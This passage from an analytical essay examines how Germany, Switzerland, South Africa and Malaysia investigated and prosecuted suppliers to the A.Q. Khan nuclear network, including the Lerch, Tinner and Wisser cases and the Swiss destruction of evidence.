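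Piffl, who was involved in the 1979 sale, was another of Mebus's sons-in-law. From 1988 he supplied Khan's laboratory with thousands of small aluminium tubes that draw gas out of a centrifuge, under contracts with the Pakistani embassy in Bonn. The reformed licensing office did not catch him. When he asked about exporting a machine for shaping the tubes, the office raised doubts about the Pakistani institute that was to receive it. Piffl then named a ballpoint pen maker as the recipient, and the office did not object.

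Piffl was less successful in October 1993, when he presented 1,000 tubes at Stuttgart airport as casings for pens. Customs held the consignment and asked for confirmation that it needed no licence. He produced a statement in the pen maker's name that he had written and signed himself. Investigators had been listening to his calls and already knew where the tubes were going, so they seized them.

At his trial, Piffl argued that the control list did not cover the tubes because they were unfinished and still had to be bent into shape. The Stuttgart court rejected this because a note extended the list to parts specially designed for a listed product, and because the remaining work was easy. The court also found that Piffl should have known of a possible nuclear use, partly because of his long acquaintance with Khan and other Pakistani scientists, according to exportcontrols.info's *Team GmbH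 and Ernest Piffl*. In July 1998, two months after Pakistan's first nuclear tests, the court sentenced him to three years and nine months in prison and fined him 432,000 marks. He had been an informant for German foreign intelligence, and after his conviction he helped it expose an order that the Dutch trader Henk Slebos was to ship to Pakistan.

The case was an improvement on Migule's, but it took nearly five years from seizure to judgment, and Piffl had been shipping the tubes for five years before that.

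### The aluminium tubes for North Korea

Hans-Werner Truppel, who bought the tubing for North Korea, was not one of Khan's suppliers, but his case tested the catch-all control. According to Bauer and Wetter, a former North Korean diplomat asked him to obtain 22 tons of aluminium tubes, which arrived from Britain in September 2002. Truppel had traded in harmless goods for years, and the customs office in Aalen trusted him. When he presented the export declaration, an officer stamped it without inspecting the tubes or asking where they were. Truppel did not mention that he had received a fax that morning from the North Korean naming a project in China as the destination.

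A foreign intelligence service warned Germany the next day. The customs criminal office told Truppel that he could not export the tubes without a licence and that trying to do so would be a crime. He applied, and the licensing office refused four months later. Meanwhile Truppel, who feared a heavy loss, had found a Hamburg company to ship the tubes to the original customer. He told the firm storing the tubes that they were going back to Britain, but put them on a French ship bound for China.

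The tubes were supposed to be under surveillance, but investigators learned of their removal only when they checked the store. French officials helped them stop the ship at a port in Egypt, and the tubes came back to Hamburg. The Stuttgart court sentenced Truppel to four years under the War Weapons Control Act. (Bauer and Wetter date the conviction to 2002, which their own chronology rules out.)

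The catch-all control made the prosecution much easier, though it did not physically stop the export. Rietz had warned that such rules are hard to enforce when they depend on what an exporter knew, because buyers hide their purpose and official warnings often come late. But the authorities had warned Truppel in person, so he could hardly plead ignorance. Bauer and Wetter thought the case supported a power to confiscate goods before an expected offence, and Germany introduced one in 2007.

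The inquiry into the tubes also led customs to a businessman near Munich, whom Ricke calls V. He had been selling vacuum equipment, carbon fibre and other goods to front companies for Pakistan's nuclear programme. In November 2005 a Munich court convicted him on 23 counts and sentenced him to seven years and three months, then the longest sentence any German court had passed for a proliferation offence.

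### Lerch's second case

Lerch's work for Libya ran from 1999 to 2003, long after the reforms. Swiss authorities arrested him in 2004 and extradited him to Germany in June 2005. A German diplomat later said that the treason law, the Foreign Trade Act and the more severe War Weapons Control Act could all have applied (Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*). Prosecutors first charged Lerch with treason, but Switzerland required them to drop that charge as part of the extradition (Time, 2011).

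Lerch's trial opened in Mannheim in March 2006, making him the first member of the network to appear in court, according to JURIST's *Nuclear secrets trial begins for German engineer* (2006). The Los Angeles Times' *German Trial Promises a Look Into the Nuclear Black Market* reports that prosecutors alleged he had received $34 million. The case collapsed after the judges found that the government had withheld documents, according to DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia*. A change in the law had meanwhile moved such cases from state to federal jurisdiction, causing further delay.

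Lerch's second trial began before the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart in June 2008, and the next month he unexpectedly gave evidence. He said that he had met Khan in 1976, when a Pakistani delegation visited Leybold-Heraeus, and had then travelled to Pakistan about twice a year until 1981 to give technical advice. He said it had never crossed his mind that the work was for anything but nuclear energy. The American consulate in Frankfurt noted in a cable that he could not explain how he had advised on the goods without knowing what the deals were for (Scoop's *Defendant Testifies on Relationship with A.Q. Khan in Export Control Trial* (2008)).

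Lerch's lawyers and the prosecutors began negotiating in August. He agreed to plead guilty in return for a sentence of no more than six years, and on 16 October the court gave him five and a half. (Ricke gives the sentence as five years.) According to a second consular cable, Scoop's *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008), Lerch confessed that he had helped design and produce the piping for Libya's centrifuge plant and was a long-standing associate of Khan.

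Reports of the judgment differ over what Lerch knew. According to The Jerusalem Post's *German guilty of aiding Libya with nukes*, Judge Jürgen Niemeyer said that Lerch had supplied the equipment knowing that Libya was trying to build nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today reported that Germany had been unable to substantiate that he was knowingly involved in a weapons programme, and that the court had only noted the IAEA's finding that the piping was meant for Libya. The second account is probably safer to rely on because it draws on the court's written statement. The prosecutor told the court that Lerch had helped Libya but had not been a member of Khan's network (DW's *Nuclear Advice* (2008)). That concession mattered because acting as part of a group was one of the grounds for a sentence of up to 15 years.

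The prosecutors settled because they lacked evidence. One of them told the consulate that they had sent 15 requests for help to foreign governments, and that only Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia had properly answered. The United States and Britain were among those that replied in part or not at all. South Africa's refusal hurt the case most, because much of the evidence was thought to be there. Gerhard Wisser, who had arranged the South African work, did not testify. Malaysia would not let Tahir travel and sent his written testimony instead, which was inadmissible because Lerch had a right to question his accusers.

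Lerch did not return to prison. The court counted the 22 months he had spent in custody before the trial and took off another year because the proceedings had lasted too long. According to the cable, that left a year and a half on probation. Those deductions alone would reduce his 66-month sentence to 32 months, not 18, but the difference may reflect parole and the months he had spent on trial, both of which his lawyers expected to count. He also had to pay the state €3.5 million, roughly what the court thought he had earned and about an eighth of what prosecutors had originally alleged.

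### A late reform or missing evidence?

The reform clearly came too late to stop the supplies to Pakistan. Migule's factory was already running, Mebus was dying, and some of the offences were too old to prosecute. Lerch had made his contacts and learned the business when he risked at most three years in prison. A tougher law in 1977 might have broken up this circle before it had anything to sell to Libya, but only if officials had been willing to apply it, and the Migule case gives little reason to think they would have been.

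Lerch began his work for Libya seven years after the second reform, and the court could in principle have given him 15 years, so timing does not explain what happened in 2008. The problem was evidence held abroad, much as in 1992, when Switzerland's refusal of legal assistance had kept the export charge out of court. The proof of what Lerch knew was mostly in South Africa, in Malaysia and in the files of foreign intelligence services, and no change to German penalties could have brought it before the court in Stuttgart. In the successful prosecutions, such proof was in Germany. Investigators had Piffl's telephone calls, they had warned Truppel themselves, and they found V.'s order book when they searched his office.

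This makes missing evidence the better explanation for Lerch's light punishment. It is harder to tell whether the new penalties deterred anyone else, because exporters who were deterred left no court records. V. was evidently not deterred. Customs officers first searched his premises in June 2003, and he continued committing the offences for which the Munich court convicted him until October 2004.

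## Why did Switzerland take eight years to convict the Tinner family?

Swiss federal prosecutors opened a case against the brothers Marco and Urs Tinner on 13 October 2004, and later added their father, Friedrich. On 25 September 2012 a court convicted all three of promoting the manufacture of nuclear weapons, under a plea bargain that sent none of them back to prison. The early German suppliers had benefited from weak laws, but the Tinners faced up to ten years in prison under a statute that fitted their conduct fairly well. Their case took so long partly because the evidence was spread over many countries, and partly because the Swiss government, under pressure from the United States, blocked one part of the prosecution and then destroyed most of the evidence for the rest.

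### What the family supplied

Friedrich Tinner, a specialist in valves and vacuum technology, had been in contact with Khan since 1975, according to prosecution documents reported in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The Swiss Federal Criminal Court's *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012) describes the family's later work, with charges covering 13 groups of acts between 1998 and June 2003. The Tinners bought machine tools for a training workshop in Dubai, supplied it with small test installations and taught technicians there. They also redrew technical drawings, found equipment for workshops in Turkey and for the Malaysian factory where Urs Tinner worked, and made 1,382 valves for the enrichment plant, but delivered only some of them.

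Friedrich contributed his contacts, Urs worked abroad alongside Tahir, and Marco ran the companies and their accounts. An official accounting report found that the family and its companies had received 22.5 million francs for Tahir's orders between 1996 and October 2002. About 9.3 million of this went to suppliers. The court could not establish how the three had divided their earnings.

Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies called the Tinners "absolutely central to the Khan network" in DW's *Swiss court ends nuclear puzzle* (2012). The court considered their role more limited, finding that they had worked almost entirely under Tahir's direction, had no contact with the Libyan regime, and had supplied equipment suited to testing and training rather than to a full plant. But Libya was short of engineers, so the training may have been worth more to it than the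 quantity of hardware suggests.

### The laws that applied

Parliament passed two statutes on the same day in December 1996. The Goods Control Act covers dual-use goods and requires a licence to move listed items across the border. Its list included centrifuges and their specially designed parts, but the act did not prohibit making or storing them in Switzerland. Marco said he had not considered his early deliveries critical because the goods were not made of the materials named in the list.

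The War Material Act was better suited to the case because it prohibits promoting the manufacture of nuclear weapons, whether or not the goods involved are on a list. The penalty is one to ten years in prison, and a court can add a monetary penalty of up to about five million francs. The maximum sentence is 15 years for several offences together and 12 months for negligence. Where both acts apply, the War Material Act takes precedence. Which act applied made a large difference to the possible punishment, because ignoring a temporary export ban under the dual-use rules was only a contravention, the lowest class of Swiss offence.

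*3 Lessons From Switzerland's Weak Punishment of Nuclear Smugglers* (Wagner, 2025) nevertheless blames weak export law. It cites the firm VAT, which the Swiss government allowed to export enrichment components because only complete centrifuges were banned. That was a serious gap when Pakistan was buying equipment for its own plant, but the later export control list also covered parts.

The War Material Act still left prosecutors with two difficulties. They had to prove that the Tinners at least accepted the possibility that they were helping a weapons programme. Much of the work also took place abroad, where the act applied to Swiss citizens and residents only if they had violated an international agreement binding on Switzerland. The court noted that the obvious agreement, the NPT, binds only states. It convicted the Tinners anyway, but a defence lawyer in a contested trial would probably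 have argued this point more forcefully.

A third set of rules applied to the family's work for the CIA. The Swiss criminal code forbids unauthorised acts on behalf of a foreign state and intelligence work against another state. These count as political offences, so prosecutors need permission from the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, to pursue them.

### The contract with the CIA

Albright and Rietz attended the trial and report in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* what the family said there about the CIA. Friedrich testified that he alone had made the first contact with the agency and had then expected his sons to join him. The family signed a contract dated 18 June 2003 with a CIA front company, Big Black River Technologies, for one million dollars. The CIA also bought some of the valves that the Tinners had made for the network and could no longer sell. Marco complained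 in court that the CIA had not paid for them in full.

Press reports had put Urs's recruitment earlier, in about 2000 or 2001. If they were right, he was already an informant during much of his work in Malaysia. That would have helped his defence, yet he did not contradict his father's later date in court. But he said very little about the CIA, so his silence is weak evidence for that date.

When the judges asked Friedrich why he had not told the Swiss authorities, he replied that the matter had been "in good hands" with the Americans. The judges thought the family had acted mainly for money, at a time when Tahir was slow to pay, and out of fear of what would happen if they refused. They were not persuaded that the family had acted to stop proliferation.

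### The investigation and the detentions

American officials tried to prevent a prosecution from the start. Albright and Rietz report that US officials vouched for the Tinners in private meetings with the Swiss in early 2004, and that more senior officials pressed for favourable treatment as the evidence grew. Their institute had assisted the Swiss prosecutors, so Albright and Rietz were not neutral, but Swiss official records confirm that Washington put pressure on the Swiss government.

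German police arrested Urs on 8 October 2004, and Germany extradited him to Switzerland the following May. Swiss police arrested Marco and Friedrich in September 2005. Friedrich spent nearly five months in custody, Marco more than 40 and Urs more than 50. The courts kept the brothers in detention for fear that they would flee, perhaps with the CIA's help.

Between December 2004 and October 2007, investigators sent 22 requests for legal assistance to 17 countries. By the end of May 2006 the federal police had finished a report with 39 binders of supporting documents. The next step was for the federal investigating magistrate, an independent official who prepared cases for possible indictment, to open his own inquiry.

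In April and October 2006, prosecutors also asked the Federal Council for permission to charge the Tinners and the American agents over their intelligence work. When they applied to the magistrate in March 2007, he declined to begin until the council had decided. The council refused both requests on 29 August 2007. The refusal ruled out the charges most embarrassing to Washington but left the nuclear charges in place.

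### The order to destroy the files

In July 2006 the American attorney general told the Swiss justice minister, Christoph Blocher, that the seized files contained designs for nuclear weapons. On 12 November 2007 Blocher told his cabinet colleagues that possessing the files was a serious problem and that the United States was pressing Switzerland to hand them over or destroy them. His ministry proposed destroying them, while acknowledging that this would remove most of the evidence and that prosecutors would probably have to drop the case. The Federal Council approved the proposal two days later, using its emergency powers under the constitution.

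The order covered everything the police had seized from the family, including business records that had nothing to do with weapon design. Albright and Rietz put the loss at about 500 gigabytes, or 900,000 files, from more than 80 computer drives. IAEA officials supervised the destruction. Parliament's intelligence oversight delegation learned of the order only when it questioned the ministry in February 2008, and even then it did not realise that the government was about to destroy all the seized material that month.

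In May 2008 the Basler Zeitung revealed that the authorities had destroyed about 100 binders, according to Expatica (2008). A week later Pascal Couchepin, who held the rotating presidency, read out a statement confirming the destruction and declined to answer questions.

### Treaty duty or interference?

Couchepin said that the files contained detailed plans for nuclear weapons, centrifuges and missile delivery systems. In Swissinfo's *Government confirms nuclear papers destroyed*, he argued that the NPT did not allow Switzerland to keep them, given the risk that they could reach "a terrorist organisation or a non-authorised state". The justice ministry later argued that a sovereign state should destroy such plans itself rather than give them to a foreign nuclear power. In *Fall Tinner* (EJPD, 2009), its statement on the oversight delegation's findings, the ministry maintained that the government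 had handled the whole affair lawfully.

The delegation had concluded the opposite that January. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation's *Fall Tinner* (2009) found that the order was neither urgent nor proportionate, as emergency powers require. There was no specific threat, and the government could have secured the documents better. Nobody had separated the weapon designs from the other evidence in time, so all of it was destroyed. The United States had also suggested that a recognised nuclear-weapon state keep the designs and give Swiss prosecutors continued access, but the Federal Council never discussed this offer.

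The treaty argument became weaker still when the government consulted the IAEA in 2009. The agency replied that holding weapon designs was in principle incompatible with the duties of a state without nuclear weapons, but that the purpose mattered. An IAEA expert later confirmed that Switzerland could use the designs in a prosecution. Destroying them would be safest once the case was over. International law did not prohibit Switzerland from keeping the enrichment documents. The NPT therefore gave Switzerland good reason to destroy the designs after a trial, little reason to destroy them earlier, and no reason to destroy the business records.

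The danger of a leak was more serious, because the designs might have helped a state or group that had other sources of knowledge. But the IAEA's expert said the pages he examined did not contain everything needed to build a bomb. Members of the delegation thought a sovereign state should be able to keep a hundred pages safe.

Many critics suspected that the government's real purpose was to protect the CIA. The timing supports this suspicion, since the Federal Council issued the destruction order 11 weeks after it had refused to allow the espionage charges. But the American offer of continued access fits poorly with a simple plan to remove the evidence. The oversight delegation found that the council had preferred to meet American demands and had named no specific harm to Swiss foreign relations that only destruction could prevent. It did not establish that the council's motive was to protect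 the CIA.

### The copies that survived

The order failed partly because police and prosecutors had copied so much. On 16 December 2008 the prosecutor in charge found a forgotten copy of the 2006 police report and its 39 binders in his office's archive. Copies had also reached the courts through the Tinners' appeals, and investigators had shared material with foreign governments and the IAEA. But the seized computer drives and their forensic copies were permanently lost.

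The government restricted the magistrate's access to the rediscovered binders. According to the *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010) of the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen und Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, a senior justice official forbade prosecutors to tell the magistrate about them, and he learned of them when the public did, on 1 April 2009. He received 24 binders in May. In June the council ordered officials to replace 103 pages of weapon designs with descriptions and then destroy the originals. It also withheld a binder on the family's work with the Americans. The magistrate could eventually read the enrichment documents but could not add them to his case file. The delegation called this absurd, because Swiss law would have let a private person keep the same papers at home.

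The magistrate demanded the remaining documents on 2 July, and the Federal Council refused. The Federal Criminal Court then ruled that he could take them by force if necessary. On 9 July, with help from the Bern cantonal police, he searched the offices of the federal police. He did not find the files, but he left with a safe that he thought contained the keys to them. The Federal Supreme Court might have been able to stop the destruction, but a legal expert told the Basler Zeitung (2009) that it could act only on an appeal, which the Tinners' lawyers would have to bring. After objections from the oversight delegation, the government agreed later that month to postpone destroying the designs.

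### The plea bargain

The magistrate finished his inquiry in December 2010 and recommended charges against the three Tinners and a fourth person (Bundesstrafgericht, 2014). He believed that Friedrich had known from a first meeting in 1997 that the parts were for Libya, and that all three Tinners should have recognised a military purpose after Pakistan's nuclear tests of May 1998. But Friedrich had said he assumed the customer was Pakistan, and Urs had told German investigators that he learned of the Libyan destination only shortly before the seizure of the BBC China.

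Prosecutors accepted the family's request in November 2011 for a shortened procedure, in which the accused admit the charges and the two sides agree on a sentence that the court can accept or reject. The final agreement gave Urs 50 months and Marco 41, almost exactly the time each had already spent in custody. (Albright and Rietz give 2.4 years for Marco, which conflicts with the judgment.) Friedrich received a suspended sentence of 24 months and a monetary penalty of about 70,000 francs.

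The judges considered these sentences inadequate. If they had imposed only prison terms for what the family admitted, they would have given the sons about five years each and Friedrich clearly more. They refused to treat the work for the CIA as mitigating, partly because it was itself an offence. They also found it hard to understand why the government had removed the records that might have shown what the work achieved.

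The judges accepted the bargain because an ordinary trial was riskier. The prosecutor told them that he would have great difficulty proving the charges at such a trial, and more charges would expire before it could end. The judges reasoned that an acquittal would do nothing to deter proliferation. Albright and Rietz believe that enough evidence had resurfaced for "a compelling case", but the prosecutor's warning is better evidence of the strength of his case, even though he also had an interest in defending the deal.

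### How much the interference cost

Government interference probably added two to three years to the Tinner case. As a rough comparison, Germany convicted Lerch four years after his arrest, despite a collapsed first trial and poor cooperation from other countries. The Tinner investigation moved at a reasonable pace until the police finished their report in May 2006. The magistrate then had to wait 22 months to open his inquiry while the government considered the espionage charges and destroyed the files. His inquiry took 33 months, and for part of that time the head of the federal police forbade police officers to help find copies of the files. The plea bargain and the hearing took the last 21 months.

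The interference had less effect on the sentences. The court estimated that without it, the sons would have received about ten months more for the acts they admitted. Friedrich benefited most, because the judges held him most responsible and he avoided a long prison term. A fuller file might have supported more charges, but prosecutors would still have faced other problems. Tahir had answered Swiss prosecutors' questions only by telephone, and the case file did not show that he or the main technical expert had been formally instructed as the law requires, so the court could not treat their statements as full evidence. The United States also refused to provide legal assistance.

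The destruction of the files did more damage to the inquiry into the money and the CIA. Prosecutors limited the charges to the period before the CIA contract because, without the files, they had to assume in the family's favour that later shipments were part of a counter-proliferation effort. Marco said his accounts had been among the destroyed records. The court confiscated almost 170,000 francs of American money and about 14,500 francs from Urs, but agreed to waive any claim to the rest of the 22.5 million.

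## Why did South Africa's export laws not detect a plant being built for Libya?

South Africa's export laws depended on companies to apply for permission, and the company that built the piping for Libya's enrichment plant never did. The country had many of the rules that were missing or weak elsewhere. Its lists covered the equipment Libya wanted, and a firm needed permission to make that equipment as well as to export it. Yet the company worked on the piping near Johannesburg for about three years, apparently without any South African official noticing. Police found the finished system in September 2004, after Libya had given up its nuclear programme and American investigators in Libya had come across a machine that had once been in the same factory. South Africa convicted its main suspect in 2007, five years before Switzerland convicted the Tinners.

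### The laws in force

South Africa came late to nuclear export controls because it had long been a target of them. The apartheid government built nuclear weapons while under international sanctions. It then gave the weapons up, joined the NPT in 1991 and accepted inspections under the IAEA's *Agreement of 16 September 1991*.

Two statutes applied to manufacturers. The Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 1993 lets ministers declare goods controlled, and the Nuclear Energy Act of 1999 covers nuclear equipment and material. The charges prosecutors later brought show that, together, the acts required a manufacturer to have a permit to import or export a controlled machine, and official permission to make components for an enrichment plant even if they never left the country. Swiss law on dual-use goods did not go that far. Abdul Minty, who chaired South Africa's non-proliferation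 council, told the IAEA's board that the legislation and its regulations were in place only from 1994 (Minty 2007, *A Minty on illicit international nuclear weapons proliferation network*).

South Africa joined the NSG in 1995 and was also a member of the Zangger Committee. Membership imposed no duties on companies, but it gave the government lists of goods to control. The piping systems were on the NSG's trigger list, and a lathe that the network sent to the factory was on the dual-use list. Prosecutors therefore did not need a catch-all control, which covers unlisted goods.

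South Africa also had an Additional Protocol in force by 2005, when Blackford wrote. The protocol required the government, rather than the factory, to report to the IAEA. Blackford does not mention piping among the products whose manufacture a government must declare, so South Africa would probably have had to report the piping system only when someone exported it.

### Wisser, Geiges and Meyer

Gerhard Wisser, a German mechanical engineer, founded the company that became Krisch Engineering in 1971. It was the South African agent for Leybold-Heraeus, the vacuum-pump maker that employed Lerch. Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer, joined Krisch in the 1970s and became a director in 1981. Johan Meyer worked in South Africa's enrichment programme in the 1980s and later built up his own firm, Tradefin Engineering, in Vanderbijlpark.

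The state knew that all three had worked for the apartheid nuclear programme. In an affidavit cited by the Los Angeles Times, the head of South Africa's counter-proliferation office said that Krisch had imported equipment for the programme in violation of sanctions. In 1984 Wisser applied for a gun permit, saying that he often carried classified documents. German authorities withdrew the export privileges of another of Wisser's companies after learning of its shipments to South Africa.

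The men also found customers abroad. The prosecutors' charge sheet, reported in the Mail & Guardian's *SA's nuclear bazaar* (2006), alleges that in the late 1980s Geiges asked Meyer to make part of an enrichment plant for a client that turned out to be Pakistan. It also alleges that Wisser had an employee make flow meters for India's programme. The sales to Pakistan continued until 1995, by which time South Africa had made them illegal.

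### The order from Dubai

By Wisser's account, the Libyan job began at a dinner in Dubai in late 1999, though the charge sheet dates his first technical discussions there, with Lerch and others, to July. At the dinner, Tahir, the network's organiser, asked whether Krisch could make "certain pipe work systems" for a client he did not name. Krisch no longer made piping, so Tahir offered Wisser a finder's fee. Wisser was going through an expensive divorce and wanted the money. Tahir claimed the pipes were for an Emirati oil refinery. Wisser told the police that he "couldn't quite believe it" but did not pursue the matter.

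Meyer took the job and began work early in 2000. Tahir refused to meet him and had Wisser pass on messages by telephone. The drawings from Pakistan were so poor that Wisser lent Geiges to Meyer to improve them and help supervise the work. According to Wisser, Meyer received 38 million rand, or about €5 million at the Mail & Guardian's exchange rate. Wisser admitted receiving only his commission of about a million, which Tahir paid in three instalments to accounts in Zurich, Dubai and Liechtenstein. German investigators believed Wisser had received up to ten times as much.

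By May 2003 the system stood two storeys high in Meyer's workshop, complete and tested. Two men who said they were Egyptians spent a week examining it. The charge sheet describes a visit by two Libyans in June 2002, so there may have been two inspections, or one of the dates is wrong. Meyer gave the visitors a list of questions, including who would receive the system, but got no answers. His staff then photographed the system, took it apart and packed it into 11 shipping containers in the order the buyers would need the pieces.

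The sources also give different figures for the plant's capacity. Soon after the raid, the Los Angeles Times reported a capacity of 1,000 centrifuges, based on interviews, drawings and affidavits. The charge sheet gives 5,832, which may be more accurate because prosecutors had longer to study the equipment. At either capacity, the plant would have served only some of the 10,000 centrifuges that Libya had ordered.

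According to the charge sheet, the network planned to send the containers out through Mozambique, with a false contract for water-treatment plants in Jordan. But Meyer never received shipping instructions. It is unclear why the network waited through the summer of 2003. In October the American and Italian authorities stopped the ship BBC China, and two months later Libya abandoned its nuclear weapons programme.

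### Why no permit, inspection or declaration exposed the plant

Tradefin did not apply for a permit, so licensing officials had no application to review. Albrecht Migule had exported a whole factory from Germany 20 years earlier, also without applying for a permit. South Africa's rule on manufacture was stricter than most, but it worked only if the manufacturer obeyed it or someone checked.

IAEA inspectors had no reason to visit, because Tradefin held no uranium. Meyer's lawyer said that his client never hid the project and built it where visitors to the factory could see it. A visitor without special training would probably have seen only pipes, pumps and valves, so "water purification" could serve as a cover story. The Additional Protocol did not help either, because the government could not report work it did not know about and the piping was never exported.

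Officials had their best chance to detect the plant when it received a lathe meant for making centrifuge rotors. The lathe arrived from a Dubai company in late 2000, stood in the factory for months and went back in December 2001, because Meyer could not get the special steel in South Africa. If the factory had made the rotors, the government would have had to declare that work to the IAEA once the protocol was in force. The lathe needed a permit each time it crossed the border, and it had none. The police found records of its movements when they eventually looked, so the authorities probably had the information but did not recognise its significance. The minister's declaration of April 2002, which put the NSG's dual-use list into South African law, came after the lathe had left. But Wisser later pleaded guilty to moving it illegally, so an earlier rule must have covered it.

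The government could also have monitored the few South African engineers who had built enrichment equipment, many of whom the state had employed. Yet the illegal exports to Pakistan in 1995 seem to have gone undiscovered until the investigation of the Libyan order. Blackford doubted that South Africa's controls could detect even major transfers of trigger-list goods.

### From Libya back to the factory

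Tahir told the Malaysian police much about the network but did not mention South Africa. The lead came from Libya, where American investigators found the lathe and a trail of import and export records. In December 2003 the United States asked South Africa to investigate Tradefin. South African police found only that the company had imported one lathe and sent it back.

Those inquiries alerted Wisser. He told Meyer to melt down the equipment and burn the drawings. He also destroyed evidence at Krisch and travelled to Dubai for instructions. According to the charge sheet, he texted Meyer from there that "the bird must be destroyed, feathers and all". Meyer refused. His lawyer said Meyer thought of the system as a work of art, and it belonged to a client. Most of the evidence survived for about nine months after the American request because Meyer chose to keep it.

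German investigators questioned Wisser about a month before his arrest, according to the Mail & Guardian. DW, citing earlier press reports, credits American and German intelligence with uncovering the plan to export the piping. On 1 September 2004, South African police searched Tradefin and Swiss police searched Lerch's office. Besides the containers, the South Africans found five trunks of designs, manuals and photographs, and a videotape of the inside of Khan's laboratory.

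### The plea agreements

Police arrested Meyer the next day. Dawn's *Enrichment material seized* reports that the first charges concerned the lathe and the manufacture of nuclear equipment. Within a week he had agreed to testify, and prosecutors withdrew the charges (Mail & Guardian's *Nuclear director turns state witness* (2004)). He admitted in a sworn statement that he had known the system was for a nuclear plant, though his lawyer said he did not know it was for Libya. Meyer had built the system, but he went unpunished in return for evidence against the two people who had brought him the work.

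Police then arrested Wisser and Geiges, who were freed on bail in November. Both said they had believed the equipment was for purifying water. A magistrate found that their account lacked "the ring of truth", but prosecutors still had to disprove it. The IAEA helped prosecutors show what the equipment was for. Minty complained that some countries ideally placed to provide evidence gave little or none. Prosecutors thanked six governments, including Malaysia, Switzerland and the United States. Germany was not among them, and German prosecutors made a similar complaint about South Africa in Lerch's case.

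The indictment had ten counts, six on Libya and four on Pakistan. Prosecutors were ready for trial in early 2006, but the accused obtained postponements. Late that year, doctors diagnosed Geiges with terminal cancer. On 4 September 2007, Wisser pleaded guilty to seven counts. The National Prosecuting Authority's *S v Gerhard Wisser* (2007) sets out the sentence the court approved.

| Conduct | Sentence |
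|---|---|
| Importing and exporting the lathe, making the Libyan system and trying to export it | 3 years' correctional supervision, and 10 years in prison, suspended |
| Making three autoclaves (heated pressure vessels) and exporting them to Pakistan, 1994–1995 | 5 years in prison, suspended |
| Forging order forms to obtain vacuum equipment for Pakistan, 1995 | 3 years in prison, suspended |

The prison terms add up to 18 years, which Arms Control Today reported as Wisser's sentence without saying that the court had suspended it. According to an American embassy cable, Scoop's *Cablegate* (2007), 15 of the 18 years were suspended and the other three were to be spent under house arrest. The prosecutors' breakdown is the better authority, and it lists all 18 years as suspended, with the house arrest added to them. Under either account, the sentence meant three years of house arrest and no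 prison. Wisser's lawyer told reporters that he was very pleased "because he's not going to jail" (Oneindia (2007)). Wisser is known to have spent only about two months in custody in South Africa, before he got bail.

The financial penalty was heavier. Wisser gave up €2.8 million and 6 million rand as proceeds of crime. The euros alone were nearly three times the commission he had admitted to, which suggests the German investigators were right to doubt him. Some of the money may have come from Pakistan, however. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Krisch itself as redundant.

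Geiges pleaded guilty to five counts in February 2008. The Mail & Guardian's *Nuclear trial* (2008) reports that he received a fully suspended 13-year sentence and forfeited €50,000 and about 74,000 Swiss francs. He and Wisser both promised to help other investigations, though Wisser did not testify when Lerch stood trial in Stuttgart that year.

The agreements also kept much of the evidence out of public view. Prosecutors had asked to hold the trial in secret, but the Mail & Guardian and the Freedom of Expression Institute had defeated the request. The Mail & Guardian's *Nuclear traffic web stays secret* (2008) reported that Wisser's agreement mentioned enrichment equipment for "a country other than Pakistan" and that Geiges's did not. Prosecutors would not name the country. Unnamed sources told the newspaper it was Iran, a friend of South Africa, but there is no public confirmation. Prosecutors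 denied that they had settled to avoid embarrassment, and Geiges had been seeking a deal since at least March 2006.

### Success or failure of detection?

Minty presented the case to the IAEA as one of the first successful prosecutions of the network and as proof of South Africa's commitment to the NPT. He chaired the council responsible for the controls, so he had an interest in saying so, but the claim has some merit. South Africa seized the whole system, told the IAEA at once and convicted both men within three and a half years of their arrest, while Germany's first trial of Lerch collapsed. South Africa's law helped by making it an offence to build the system, so prosecutors did not have to show that it had reached Libya.

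Export controls, however, failed in this case. The system was complete and packed 16 months before the raid, and nothing in South Africa had raised an alarm. If the shipping instructions had come in the summer of 2003, the containers would probably have left the country, just as the lathe had in 2001.

Foreign intelligence was only partly responsible for the discovery. American agencies had partly penetrated the network by 2000, yet the Los Angeles Times described the South African branch as previously undetected. The decisive lead came after Libya let investigators in and they traced the lathe to Tradefin. South African police could also have traced it, starting from its import record, which dated from 2000.

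## Why had the Malaysian factory broken no Malaysian law?

In February 2004 the Malaysian police concluded that a factory near Kuala Lumpur had broken no law by making thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya. They were probably right about Malaysian law, because the country's atomic energy act apparently did not control such parts. Their arguments about international rules were weaker, and one was plainly wrong. Three months later the government used a law allowing detention without charge to hold the man who had placed the order, so no criminal court in Malaysia ever examined what he had done.

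### Tahir's order

Tahir, the network's organiser, had married a Malaysian in 1998 and become a permanent resident. According to the Inspector General of Police, Tahir planned in 2001 to make centrifuge parts in Turkey with a former Siemens employee. He instead took the work to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a company in Shah Alam with about 30 permanent staff that machined metal parts for cars and other products. A son of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi controlled the company, and Abdullah had become prime minister by the time the police began their inquiry.

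Tahir presented the order as ordinary business, and the staff thought they were making parts for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. SCOPE hired Urs Tinner as a full-time consultant in April 2002 on Tahir's recommendation. Tinner imported and installed the machine tools, some of them through companies belonging to his father and brother. SCOPE also followed Tinner's advice to buy 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German firm, Bikar Metal. The purchase aroused no suspicion because the metal was not a controlled item.

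Staff told the police that whenever they finished a component, Tinner took back his drawings and erased the copies on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, the month of the BBC China seizure, he reportedly took the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file. A delivery note from August 2002 named one Dubai company as the recipient of a consignment, but SCOPE sent the goods to another on Tinner's instructions.

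Albright and Hinderstein, cited by Blackford, estimate that SCOPE's contract covered about 15 per cent of the components that the network meant to supply to Libya. That is around 150,000 parts, at about $23 each if the contract price covered them all. But the percentage is a poor measure of how hard the parts were to make, and the police said SCOPE lacked the skill to make the rotating ones.

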